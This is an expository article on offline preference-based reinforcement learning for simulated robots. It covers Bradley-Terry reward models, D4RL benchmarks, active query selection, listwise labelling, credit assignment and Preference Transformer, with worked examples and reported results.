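# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning, and benchmarks that barely need the preference labels

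## Learning a robot policy from recorded data and comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot's controller from recordings of the robot's movement and a person's comparisons of them, without further practice by the robot or a formula that measures how well it is doing. The recorded movement may be competent or not. The person watches pairs of short clips from the recordings and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network trained on these choices assigns a numerical reward to every recorded moment, and a learning algorithm uses the rewards and the recordings to produce a controller. Researchers have tested the method mostly on a few public collections of simulated robot data. On many of these, the learning algorithm does about as well with a reward of zero everywhere as with the correct reward, so a good result there is weak evidence that the network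 captured what the person wanted.

### States, actions and rewards

One example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At each time step, the controller receives a state, numbers describing the robot's posture and speed, and outputs an action, numbers that set the torque at each joint. The hopper's state has eleven numbers and its action has three, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a number that rates the step. According to *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), the hopper's reward combines the torso's forward velocity, a bonus for surviving the step, and a penalty for forceful control.

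The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays almost always a neural network. Its quality is the discounted return, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high discounted return.

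Someone must first write the reward function, which is laborious outside a simulator. Kim and colleagues point out that a reward for stable walking has to weigh speed against energy use and how upright the torso is. On a physical robot, just measuring these may require accelerometers or motion trackers. But a person can judge in a few seconds which of two short clips shows the better hop, without writing a formula.

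### Learning without practice

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns by repeatedly acting, observing the rewards, and updating. Tucker and Levine (2020), in *Tackling Open Challenges in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this prohibitive in fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where collecting fresh data for every new policy is slow and expensive. A half-trained policy can also break the robot or hurt a bystander. Training in a simulator avoids the danger, but it requires a sufficiently accurate simulator, and skills learned in simulation often transfer badly to the real robot. Asking people for comparisons raises the same problems when the robot must first perform the behavior they will compare. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observe that recorded clips avoid these problems because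 the robot has already performed them.

The learner in this setting has an offline dataset, a fixed set of recorded trajectories that it cannot add to. The controller, or mixture of controllers, that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. Standard algorithms fail when run unchanged on such data, even though many of them already learn from stored experience.

Most of these algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. They train the estimate towards a target built from the next recorded step,

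r + γ · (highest Q over all actions in the next state).

The Q network also assigns values to actions that appear in no recording, and those values are guesses. Some are too high, and choosing the action with the highest value tends to select these. In online learning, the robot tries the overrated action, falls over, and receives a low reward, which lowers the estimate. In offline learning, the robot can't try the action, so the inflated value enters the target for the preceding state, then for the one before that, and the policy shifts towards untested actions.

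Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL*, the paper that introduced the field's main benchmark, that value estimates can diverge in this way even on recordings of an expert. In their tests on a million steps recorded from a mediocre halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, the standard algorithm Soft Actor-Critic scored −4.3 on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. Behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions without any reward, scored 36.1, and an algorithm designed for offline data scored 44.4.

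### The Bradley–Terry model

To get a reward out of comparisons one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. A person sees two segments, short stretches of trajectory of equal length. The reward model, a network with adjustable weights, gives a number to each step, and adding these up yields one sum per segment, R₁ and R₂. The model then says

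P(first segment preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Then P = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.09 / 27.47, or about 0.73. The odds in favour of the first segment are e raised to the difference between the sums, so a difference of 1 gives odds of 2.72 to 1 and a difference of 2 gives 7.4 to 1.

The person's answer is the preference label: first better, second better, or equal. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed labels probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss averaged over all labelled pairs:

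loss = −( y₁ · log P(first preferred) + y₂ · log P(second preferred) ).

Here y₁ and y₂ are 1 and 0 if the first segment was preferred, 0 and 1 if the second was preferred, and one half each for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the label agrees with the model and 1.31 if it contradicts the model, so training on a contradictory label changes the two sums much more. The loss for a tie is 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the sums are equal.

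The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73. Since both segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one stretch of hopping is better than another, but not whether the average step has a positive or negative reward. The formula also assumes that the reward of a step depends on that step alone and that people weigh all steps of a segment equally, which Kim and colleagues doubt for people watching video.

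### From recordings to a score

Learning rewards from comparisons began as an online method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it works with deep networks on complex control tasks: the agent practised, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, the reward model learned from the answers, and the agent practised further under the updated reward. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, took the practice out. In one of their demonstrations the recordings showed a ball travelling between random points of an open maze, and a person's comparisons favoured counter-clockwise movement. The resulting policy circled the maze continuously, although no recording contained a full circuit. The procedure has kept the same order since:

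1. Someone supplies an offline dataset of states, actions and next states. If the recordings carry a reward, the experimenter hides it.
2. The experimenter draws pairs of segments from the dataset, at random or by a rule that looks for informative pairs, and a person labels them.
3. The reward model fits the labels through the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The reward model's output goes onto every step of the dataset, a stage known as relabelling.
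5. An offline learner trains a policy on the relabelled dataset.
6. The experimenter runs the policy in a simulator and adds up the true reward, the benchmark's own reward function, which no earlier stage used directly.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each segment was 100 steps long, about three seconds of video, and the researchers labelled the segments themselves. Their written instructions for the hopper were to favour distance covered with low energy use, but to mark a segment down if the robot landed unsteadily. They collected 100 labels for one hopper dataset of about two million steps. Each label compared two segments, so people viewed at most 20,000 steps, about one per cent of the data, and the reward model extrapolated to the rest. The offline learner has no information about which steps a person viewed, and the person's preferences affect the final policy only through the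 numbers written in stage four.

Many experiments replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the larger sum. This is a limiting case of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing the better segment approaches 1 as both sums are multiplied by an ever larger constant. A scripted teacher can label any number of pairs at no cost, and it judges by the same standard as the final score, so it is useful for testing whether the rest of the pipeline transmits information. It is less good at standing in for people. Kim and colleagues compared scripted labels with their own and found high rates of disagreement on all their tasks. In one pair from a maze task, the program preferred the segment in which a four-legged robot was nearer the goal, but the human chose the other because the nearer robot had flipped over.

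### How offline learners stay close to the data

The repair for overrated actions is some form of restraint that keeps the policy within the data support, the states and actions that the dataset covers. Where an algorithm does this by assigning low value to whatever lies outside, the usual word is pessimism. Six algorithms come up repeatedly in work on learned and wrong rewards:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions, giving exponentially more weight to those that turned out better than the value expected in that state.
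- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values from recorded actions only, so that it never consults a guess about an unseen one, and then imitates with weights as AWR does.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes down the values of actions in general and pushes up those of the recorded actions.
- Adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC) trains the policy against a critic that looks, among value functions compatible with the data, for the one that makes the policy compare worst with the behaviour policy.
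- Pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI) rates the current policy by the lowest value that the data allow and then changes it gradually.
- Decision Transformer drops value estimates altogether and trains a sequence model to predict the recorded action from recent history and the return still to come; at run time the user requests a high return.

AWR, IQL and Decision Transformer thus all imitate the recorded data selectively, using the reward to choose what to imitate. CQL, ATAC and PSPI search for better actions, but penalize anything the recordings do not support.

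### The D4RL datasets and the normalised score

In 2022, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* described D4RL as one of the two most widely accepted benchmarks in the field, and most experiments on preference learning use it. Each task has a dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for testing the learned policy.

Three of the robots in D4RL, the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the halfcheetah, must travel forward in a vertical plane. For each, Fu and colleagues provide datasets that differ in the skill of the behaviour policy. The "random" data comes from an untrained network. For "medium", they trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, stopped early, and recorded a million steps. "Medium-replay" contains all the experience collected during training up to that level, and "medium-expert" contains equal amounts of expert and inferior data. "Expert" data comes from a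 fully trained policy.

An episode on these robots lasts at most 1,000 steps. The simulator ends a hopper or walker2d episode early if the robot falls or leans too far, whereas a halfcheetah episode always runs to the limit. Many episodes in the data end early. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 6,328 episodes for a version of hopper-medium with a million steps, an average of about 158 steps per episode. Because the hopper earns a bonus for every step it survives, a policy can collect more true reward just by staying up longer, even if it moves no faster.

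The other recurring tasks test a harder skill that Fu and colleagues call stitching, which means joining pieces of different recordings into a route that no single recording shows in full. In Maze2D, the recordings show a planner moving a ball to one random goal after another, and the learner has to reach a particular goal. AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in the same mazes and gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. Its "diverse" datasets use random starts and goals, and its "play" datasets use hand-picked ones. Behaviour cloning scored zero on all four of the medium and large AntMaze datasets in the original tests. Kitchen consists of human demonstrations with a robot arm that does subtasks such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle, and the return is the number of subtasks completed, up to four. Its "complete" dataset shows the whole job in order, "partial" includes some full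 solutions among other activity, and "mixed" contains no full solutions.

Raw returns on such different tasks are not comparable, so D4RL rescales them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

The return here is the undiscounted sum of true reward, averaged over test episodes. The 2021 paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* lists the reference returns and step limits.

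| Task | Random return | Expert return | Step limit | Ends early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | −20.27 | 3234.3 | 1,000 | on a fall |
| walker2d | 1.63 | 4592.3 | 1,000 | on a fall |
| halfcheetah | −280.18 | 12135.0 | 1,000 | never |
| AntMaze, medium and large | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | at the goal |
| Maze2D, smallest maze, sparse reward | 23.85 | 161.86 | 300 | never |

robomimic, an open-source toolkit for robot learning, reports a raw return of 1,729 for IQL on hopper-medium. Adding 20.27 and dividing by 3,254.57 gives 0.537, a normalised score of 53.7. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same reference returns for the three locomotion robots.

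The meaning of a score of 100 depends on the task. On the locomotion robots, it is the return of a trained Soft Actor-Critic agent, which a policy can exceed. On Maze2D, it is the return of the hand-designed controller that recorded the data, and on AntMaze and Kitchen, it is an estimate of the best possible score. Small gaps between scores in different papers mean little, because the datasets have gone through several versions and the Farama Foundation's later reproduction of *D4RL* does not match the original everywhere. *D5RL* (2024) proposes a replacement benchmark and argues that performance on the most widely used datasets is approaching saturation.

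## Turning comparisons into a reward for every recorded step

A few hundred labels can cover a million steps because the trained reward model predicts a reward for every step, including those nobody watched. The accuracy of these predictions outside the labelled segments depends on which segments the person compared and how much information the training loss extracts from each comparison. Most of the research has focused on one of these two factors.

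### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The algorithm of Shin and colleagues, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), keeps the usual stages but asks its questions in a loop:

1. Draw a pool of segment pairs from the offline dataset.
2. Set up the reward models with random initial weights.
3. Estimate, for every pair in the pool, how much a label would narrow down the reward.
4. Show the person the pair with the highest estimate and store the answer.
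5. Retrain the reward models on all answers so far, and return to line 3 until the budget of questions runs out. Relabelling and offline learning then follow.

Line 3 needs a measure of the model's uncertainty, but one network gives only one prediction per pair. Shin and colleagues tried two ways of getting several predictions. One was an ensemble of seven networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The other was dropout, in which a single network predicts 30 times with a different random part of its last layer switched off each time.

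They also tried two rules for choosing pairs based on the spread of predictions. The disagreement rule gives a pair the value p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that prefer the first segment. With seven networks, a four-to-three split gives 12/49, or about 0.245, and a unanimous vote gives zero. Information gain also accounts for how confident each network is. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose one network puts the probability that the first segment wins at 0.95 and another puts it at 0.05. The average is 0.5, with entropy 0.69, while each prediction on its own has entropy 0.20, so the gain is 0.49. If the two predictions are 0.51 and 0.49, the gain is almost zero, but the disagreement rule rates the two pairs the same because the vote is split evenly in both.

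Shin and colleagues chose five D4RL datasets on which the learner did clearly worse when they replaced the true reward with a constant. A scripted teacher labeled the pairs, and AWR learned the policy. On the mazes, the loop started from five random pairs and added one per round. On the halfcheetah, whose state has 17 numbers compared with four for the maze ball, it started from 50 and added ten per round. The table gives averages over three random seeds, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is AWR with the true reward. This differs from the D4RL scale.

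| Rule for choosing pairs | Maze2D-umaze | Maze2D-medium | halfcheetah-random | flow-merge-random (highway traffic) | kitchen-complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
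| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

On Maze2D-umaze, a handful of comparisons gives most of the performance of training on a million true rewards. Shin and colleagues report 15 comparisons, five random and ten chosen, but the caption to their results gives five rounds, which would make ten in total.

The evidence for choosing which pairs to ask about is weaker than the evidence for asking about preferences at all. Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement outperformed random pairs on all five tasks, but in their results random pairs scored higher on flow-merge-random, 110.1 to 89.0. Random pairs also scored higher on halfcheetah-medium-expert, which was not among the five, by 111.4 to 91.0. When CQL replaced AWR, random pairs beat ensemble disagreement on both mazes and on the hopper. The maze results also depend heavily on the choice of average.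 When Shin and colleagues recomputed them with the interquartile mean, which here gives the best and worst of the three runs a quarter of the weight of the middle one, the gap on Maze2D-medium fell from 14.8 points to 0.8. One poor run with random pairs would be enough to explain that drop.

In flow-merge, the reward model that predicted preferences more accurately produced the worse policy. After ten rounds, the ensemble trained on disagreement pairs predicted 88.1 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 84.1 per cent for the model trained on random pairs.

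Shin and colleagues also tested the method with real people. Six participants each answered 100 questions about the medium maze, and the algorithm then selected 15 of each person's answers. The answers were collected in advance because retraining an ensemble between questions would keep participants waiting too long. The true reward gives a return of 134.6. Averaged over the six participants, random selection reached 119.8 and ensemble disagreement 117.3. With everyone's answers combined, the two reached 122.5 and 122.6. Shin and colleagues attribute the similar results to the small pool, since a selection rule has only 100 pairs to choose from. That is plausible, but selecting from the full dataset, where they expect active selection to help most, would require people to wait while the ensemble retrains.

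### Getting more pairs from each answer

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same type of question but changed the order in which they asked. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list by binary insertion. Suppose the person has already ranked three segments, with A worst, then B, then C. The person compares a new segment, D, with the middle one, B. If D is better, the person compares it with C. If C wins, D belongs between B and C. Two answers have then given three new pairs: D over A, D over B and C over D. A tie ends the search early, and the new segment joins the group it tied with.

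Longer lists yield more pairs per question. Sorting eight segments takes at most 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 questions, and the finished list contains 28 pairs, or 1.6 per question. Independent sampling gives one pair per question. Choi and colleagues used 100 questions to build each list, so 500 questions produced five lists. They measured an average of 11.33 pairs per question. But each question added only 0.47 new segments on average, compared with two under independent sampling, so the 500 questions covered about 240 segments of 25 steps, or 6,000 steps in all.

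The method assumes that preferences are transitive, so if B beats A and C beats B, then C beats A, and if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. The extra pairs are deduced from the person's answers and add no new human judgement. Choi and colleagues argue that they help because a segment now appears in many comparisons. When the loss includes A against B, B against C and A against C, the reward model can learn how much better C is than A, which it can't learn from isolated pairs.

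Ties are not transitive even with Choi and colleagues' own scripted teacher, which declares a tie when two segments' summed true rewards differ by less than 12.5. If three segments have sums of 100, 110 and 120, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third do not tie. LiRE seems robust to such inconsistencies. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30 per cent of its labels flipped at random still beat independent pairs with none flipped. But with the tie threshold raised to 25, LiRE lost its advantage on a button-pressing task.

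LiRE also changes the preference formula. In place of the exponentials it uses the sums themselves,

P(first segment preferred) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

and it keeps every step's reward between 0 and 2 so that the sums stay positive. Now the ratio of the sums matters and their difference does not. Sums of 30 and 20 give 0.6, and so do 300 and 200, while 130 and 120 give 0.52. Choi and colleagues chose this linear score because it stretches the top of the scale. If some set of choices would lead the usual exponential model to sums of 1, 2 and 3 for three segments, the linear model needs sums of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 to predict the same choices, and the best segment stands well clear of the second best.

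They tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for a robot arm, using recordings they collected themselves because they didn't trust D4RL for this purpose. They trained the policies with IQL. The table shows success rates in per cent over six seeds, with 500 labels and two lengths of reward training. The "separate pairs" rows show results for the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Passes over the labels | Press button | Close box | Turn dial | Pull lever |
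|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, exponential | 300 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Ranked list, exponential | 300 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 65.9 | 57.9 |
| Ranked list, linear | 300 | 67.2 | 51.5 | 79.1 | 95.7 |
| Separate pairs, exponential | 5,000 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 60.3 | 75.9 |
| Ranked list, exponential | 5,000 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Ranked list, linear | 5,000 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 88.3 | 83.4 |
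| True reward | – | 88.3 | 93.4 | 75.4 | 98.5 |

With short training, most of the gain on the button task comes from the linear score, and the ranked list contributes little without it. After 5,000 passes, the exponential model with a ranked list has nearly caught up on the button task and is ahead on the box task. So part of the linear score's apparent advantage is that it reaches a usable reward sooner. The ranked list still helps after longer training on all four tasks. Its advantage is not universal, though. On a sweeping task with 1,000 labels and 300 passes, LiRE scored 75.9 and the ordinary reward model 90.8.

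One of the researchers also answered 200 questions by hand for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. The ordinary reward model reached 38.0 per cent and LiRE 90.7 per cent, a large gap, though from only one person and one task. In LiRE, each question depends on the previous answer, so several annotators cannot work on the same list at once.

### One label for many steps

A preference label judges a whole segment, but the offline learner needs a reward for each step. This is an instance of a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning called credit assignment. The Bradley–Terry loss does very little to solve it, because its slope with respect to a step's reward is the same for every step in a segment. The slope is −(1 − P) in the preferred segment and +(1 − P) in the other, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If P is 0.73, training pushes up the reward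 of each of the preferred segment's 25 steps with a strength of 0.27, whether the step shows the gripper closing on the handle or the arm drifting in empty space. The model can learn to score these steps differently only if similar steps appear in other segments with different results.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the learned rewards against the true ones. Within a segment of the box-closing task, the ordinary reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step, while the true reward rose and fell. On a task where the arm pulls out a peg, more than 40 per cent of steps have a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model put most of them around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues blame the loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher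 sum. Strictly, the loss keeps separating them, but with a gradient that shrinks from 0.27 at a difference of 1 to under 0.01 at a difference of 5. A difference of 5 spread over 25 steps is only 0.2 per step, so a reward that is flat within each segment can fit the labels almost perfectly.

Their remedy, search-based preference weighting, borrows information from an expert demonstration. For every step of a labelled segment, the algorithm finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d between them. The step's weight is

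w = exp(−d/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over the segment),

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the weights favour the closest steps. The weighted sum of rewards then replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a segment of three steps at distances 0, 0.7 and 1.4, with τ at 0.7 (the best value in their tests), the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two-thirds of the credit goes to the step that matches the demonstration. A very large τ makes the weights equal and brings back the ordinary model.

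The weights also apply to the losing segment, so the steps most like the demonstration get most of the blame. This is reasonable if people judge by progress at a few key moments, as Gao and colleagues assume. It is less reasonable if a person rejected the segment because of a blunder, since a blunder looks nothing like the demonstration and gets hardly any weight.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with IQL on the Meta-World recordings from Choi and colleagues, using five seeds, one demonstration and either 100 or 200 labels. With 200 labels on the sweeping task, their weighting method succeeded in 74.8 per cent of attempts, LiRE in 28.4 and the ordinary reward model in 23.2. On closing the box, the figures were 41.2, 25.6 and 2.0. LiRE did better on pulling a handle, 65.4 to 59.0, and by a smaller margin on the dial. These comparisons give the weighting method an advantage, because it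 is the only one of the three that learns from a demonstration. Behaviour cloning from the demonstration alone is a fairer comparison, and it succeeded in 16.8 per cent of attempts at sweeping and 17.6 at closing the box. On both tasks, combining the demonstration with the labels worked considerably better than using either alone.

Gao and colleagues got worse results by combining their weights with LiRE than by using either alone. They guess that this is because the linear score doesn't limit how far apart the weighted sums can get. More labels did not always help. On the box task, the weighting method fell from 46.8 with 100 labels to 41.2 with 200, though that drop is well within the spread between seeds.

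### Asking about value, and distrusting the answer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, used a far smaller budget of ten questions and gave two reasons why so few labels usually fail. The first is poor exploration of the dataset, because rules like OPRL's look for pairs that would improve the reward estimate, and much of that improvement is in regions that no good policy would visit. The second is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward is mistakenly too high in some places and a learner that maximises reward seeks them out.

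Their answer to poor exploration is to choose questions by value instead of by reward. The algorithm trains several reward models on the answers so far and a value function V for each of them, and then looks for the two trajectories that maximise

| (V₁(first) − V₂(first)) − (V₁(second) − V₂(second)) |

over pairs of value functions V₁ and V₂. Suppose V₁ rates the trajectories at 10 and 4 and V₂ rates them at 5 and −1. The two value functions are 5 apart on both, the expression is zero, and there is nothing to ask, because both put the first trajectory ahead by 6. If V₂ gives 5 and 9 instead, the expression is 10. Now the two value functions imply opposite choices, and an answer will count heavily against one of them.

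To limit over-optimisation, the algorithm lowers the discount factor where the value networks disagree. In each training batch, it finds the steps with the highest variance between the networks and replaces the usual discount factor there with a smaller one. Values of 0.7 to 0.8 worked best. With 0.7 in place of 0.99, everything after such a step counts for 70 per cent of its estimated value instead of 99 per cent. Because rewards in this set-up lie between 0 and 1, the smaller factor always lowers the estimate, so it is another form of pessimism, aimed at errors in the reward.

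Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with earlier methods over five seeds, using 50-step segments and IQL throughout. OPRIDE's normalised score averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks and 56.8 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 30.4 and 27.1 for OPRL. The strongest earlier method, which chooses questions for their information about the best policy, came much closer, averaging 57.0 on Meta-World and 52.8 on AntMaze.

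They then separated the effects of the two remedies on seven Meta-World tasks. With the variable discount used throughout, the average score was 58.1 with random questions, 56.8 with questions chosen by reward disagreement, and 83.5 with questions chosen by value. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for nearly two-thirds of the gain from choosing by value instead of at random. With so few labels, choosing by reward disagreement did no better than choosing at random, which agrees with the mixed results in Shin and colleagues' own tables.

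A bad learned reward can also hurt performance. On the pushing task, IQL scored 57.5 with a reward of zero everywhere, 59.1 with OPRIDE's reward and 10.6 with OPRL's. Most of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL on this task exists because OPRL's reward lowered the score. OPRIDE's use of preference labels added only 1.6 points to what IQL achieved from the recordings alone.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. One error term shrinks with the square root of the amount of recorded data, and another with the square root of the number of questions. The proof covers an idealised procedure that samples trajectories from candidate policies. The experiments use a related algorithm, so the proof does not guarantee their results.

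### Learning from the unlabelled steps first

All the methods so far train the reward model on labelled segments alone. They use the other 99 per cent of the recordings only afterwards, when the reward model rates it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, instead first learn as much as possible from the recordings without any reward, and use the preferences at the end.

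The pre-training uses an existing technique, the forward-backward representation. It starts from the successor measure, which gives, for a policy that begins with action a in state s, how much discounted time the policy will spend at each later state and action. Once this is known, values need no further learning, because

Q(s, a) = sum over all later pairs (s′, a′) of (discounted time at s′, a′) × r(s′, a′).

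The technique approximates the successor measure by a product of two networks' outputs, F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′). The forward network F describes where a policy will go from state s after action a, and the backward network B describes the state and action it reaches. The vector z, typically a few hundred numbers, identifies the task. If a reward is available, z is the average over the dataset of B(s, a) times r(s, a), and the policy for that reward picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Pre-training thus produces a family of policies, and specifying a task only requires finding its z.

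Preference labels don't include the r needed for that average. Yang, Hsu and colleagues tried fitting an ordinary reward model to the labels and using its output as r, on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The fitted rewards bunched in the middle of the range, much as Gao and colleagues found on the robot arm, and the policies performed much worse than those trained on the true reward.

So they search for z directly. They assume that the reward is a linear function of the features in B, and the pre-training already pushes those features to be uncorrelated and of equal size. Under these two conditions the task vector and the reward's coefficients are the same numbers, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

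P(first segment preferred) = exp(z · b₁) / (exp(z · b₁) + exp(z · b₂)),

where b₁ and b₂ are the averages of B over the two segments. The resulting loss is convex in z, which means that it has no false minima for the search to get stuck in. Fitting a few hundred numbers this way is a much smaller problem than training a network, and it leaves a few dozen labels less room to mislead.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe this as working without a reward model. In a sense z is a reward model, since z · B(s, a) assigns a number to every step, but it is a very constrained one whose features come from all the recordings. The average b weights all steps in a segment equally, as the plain sum does, so any distinction between a decisive step and an idle one has to come from the features.

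The search alone was not enough. Pre-training draws its task vectors at random, without reference to the person's intended task, and the z that best fits the labels can lie far from the features of the segments the person preferred. The full method, FB-PbRL, therefore uses the preference loss again to adjust F and B together with z. After this fine-tuning, segments with high true return sat closer together in the feature space on the walking task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues report that FB-PbRL outperforms earlier offline methods on simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation, with fewer labels and with noisy ones. Because the labels now change the representation as well as select a policy, the protection that comes from fitting only a few hundred numbers applies to the search but not to the fine-tuning.

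## Preference Transformer: a reward model that reads the whole segment

Search-based weighting uses an expert demonstration to work out which steps of a segment matter. Preference Transformer, a reward model that Kim and colleagues designed two years earlier, learns this from the preference labels alone. Several later studies of offline preference learning use it as a baseline.

The usual Bradley–Terry set-up assumes that a step's reward depends on that step alone (a Markovian reward) and that all steps of a segment count equally. Preference Transformer drops both assumptions. Kim and colleagues object to the first because a state may leave out something the task requires, such as how many somersaults the robot has already turned. People also watch a clip from beginning to end, so an early stumble can affect how they judge what follows.

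Preference Transformer argues against weighting every timestep equally. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments, and an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer, and moved their eyes more, at states that could bring a large reward or penalty. But the players were choosing their own next move, which is not quite the same as judging a finished clip.

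### A weighted sum of history-dependent rewards

Preference Transformer gives a segment of H steps a score

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

which takes the place of the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The reward rₜ depends on every state and action from the start of the segment up to step t. The importance weight wₜ depends on the entire segment, including the steps after t, so it can reflect what step t led to.

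The standard model from earlier work is the special case in which rₜ ignores everything before step t and every weight equals 1, so S is the plain sum of step rewards. The new model can therefore represent any pattern of preferences that the standard one can, and many others. This flexibility can be a drawback with only a few hundred labels, because the same labels now have to determine both a reward and a weight for every step.

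### Inside the network

A transformer is a network that processes a sequence using attention, in which each position takes a weighted average over other positions with weights that the network computes. Preference Transformer has two attention stages.

1. A linear layer turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers, known as an embedding. A segment of H steps gives 2H embeddings, or 200 for a segment of 100 steps. The state and action of the same step share a position embedding, a learned vector that marks their place in the segment.
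2. A causal transformer, with one layer and four attention heads, mixes each embedding with earlier ones but never with later ones. It produces one vector per step, which summarises the segment up to that step.
3. The preference attention layer maps each of these vectors to a query, a key and a value. The query and key are vectors. The value is a single number, and it serves as the reward rₜ.
4. For the query of each step, the layer takes the inner product with the keys of all H steps. A softmax (exponentiate each number, then divide by the total) turns these into H positive fractions that add up to 1. Later steps take part here, so the attention is no longer causal.
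5. The layer uses each row of fractions to average the rewards, which gives H outputs, and the average of those outputs is the score S.

The last operation amounts to the weighted sum in the formula, where wₜ is the average of the H fractions that the queries assign to step t. Nobody labels the important moments. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as before and learns whatever weights help predict the choices.

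For example, suppose a four-legged robot walks towards its goal for two steps and flips over on the third, and the network gives these steps rewards of 2, 3 and −1. If the inner products for the first query are 0, 0 and 1.1, their exponentials are 1, 1 and about 3, and dividing each by their sum gives fractions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The fractions for the other two queries in the table are also invented.

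| Query from | Fraction on step 1 | Fraction on step 2 | Fraction on step 3 | Averaged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Step 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The bottom row contains the three importance weights, and 0.13 × 2 + 0.17 × 3 − 0.70 × 1 gives the same 0.07 up to rounding. A segment in which the robot moves slowly and safely, with a reward of 1 at each step, scores 1 whatever its weights are, because they add up to 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the segment with the flip is therefore e^0.07 / (e^0.07 + e^1), or about 0.28. A plain sum would score the two segments 4 and 3, which gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the one where the robot ends on its back.

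The weights in this architecture always add up to 1, so equal weighting gives each step a weight of 1/H, and S becomes the segment's average reward instead of its total. The network can compensate by learning rewards H times as large.

### What reaches the offline learner

When relabelling the dataset, Kim and colleagues use only the predicted rewards, not the importance weights. For each recorded step, they feed the network the H transitions ending at that step and store its reward output for the last one as the step's reward. The offline learner then sums these rewards with the usual discount.

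The policy therefore maximises a different quantity from the one the model uses to predict preferences. In the example, the segment with the flip has relabelled rewards of 2, 3 and −1, which total 4, while the safe segment's total 3. The model correctly predicts that the person rejects the flip, but the segment with the flip has the higher total reward. The numbers are contrived, and a trained model need not behave this way. In the AntMaze segments that Kim and colleagues plotted, the reward stayed low while the robot struggled in a corner and flipped, and it rose as a successful robot approached the goal. The importance weight spiked at the flip and at a right turn towards the goal. But these are only two illustrative segments, and the loss doesn't train the unweighted rewards to rank segments as a person would.

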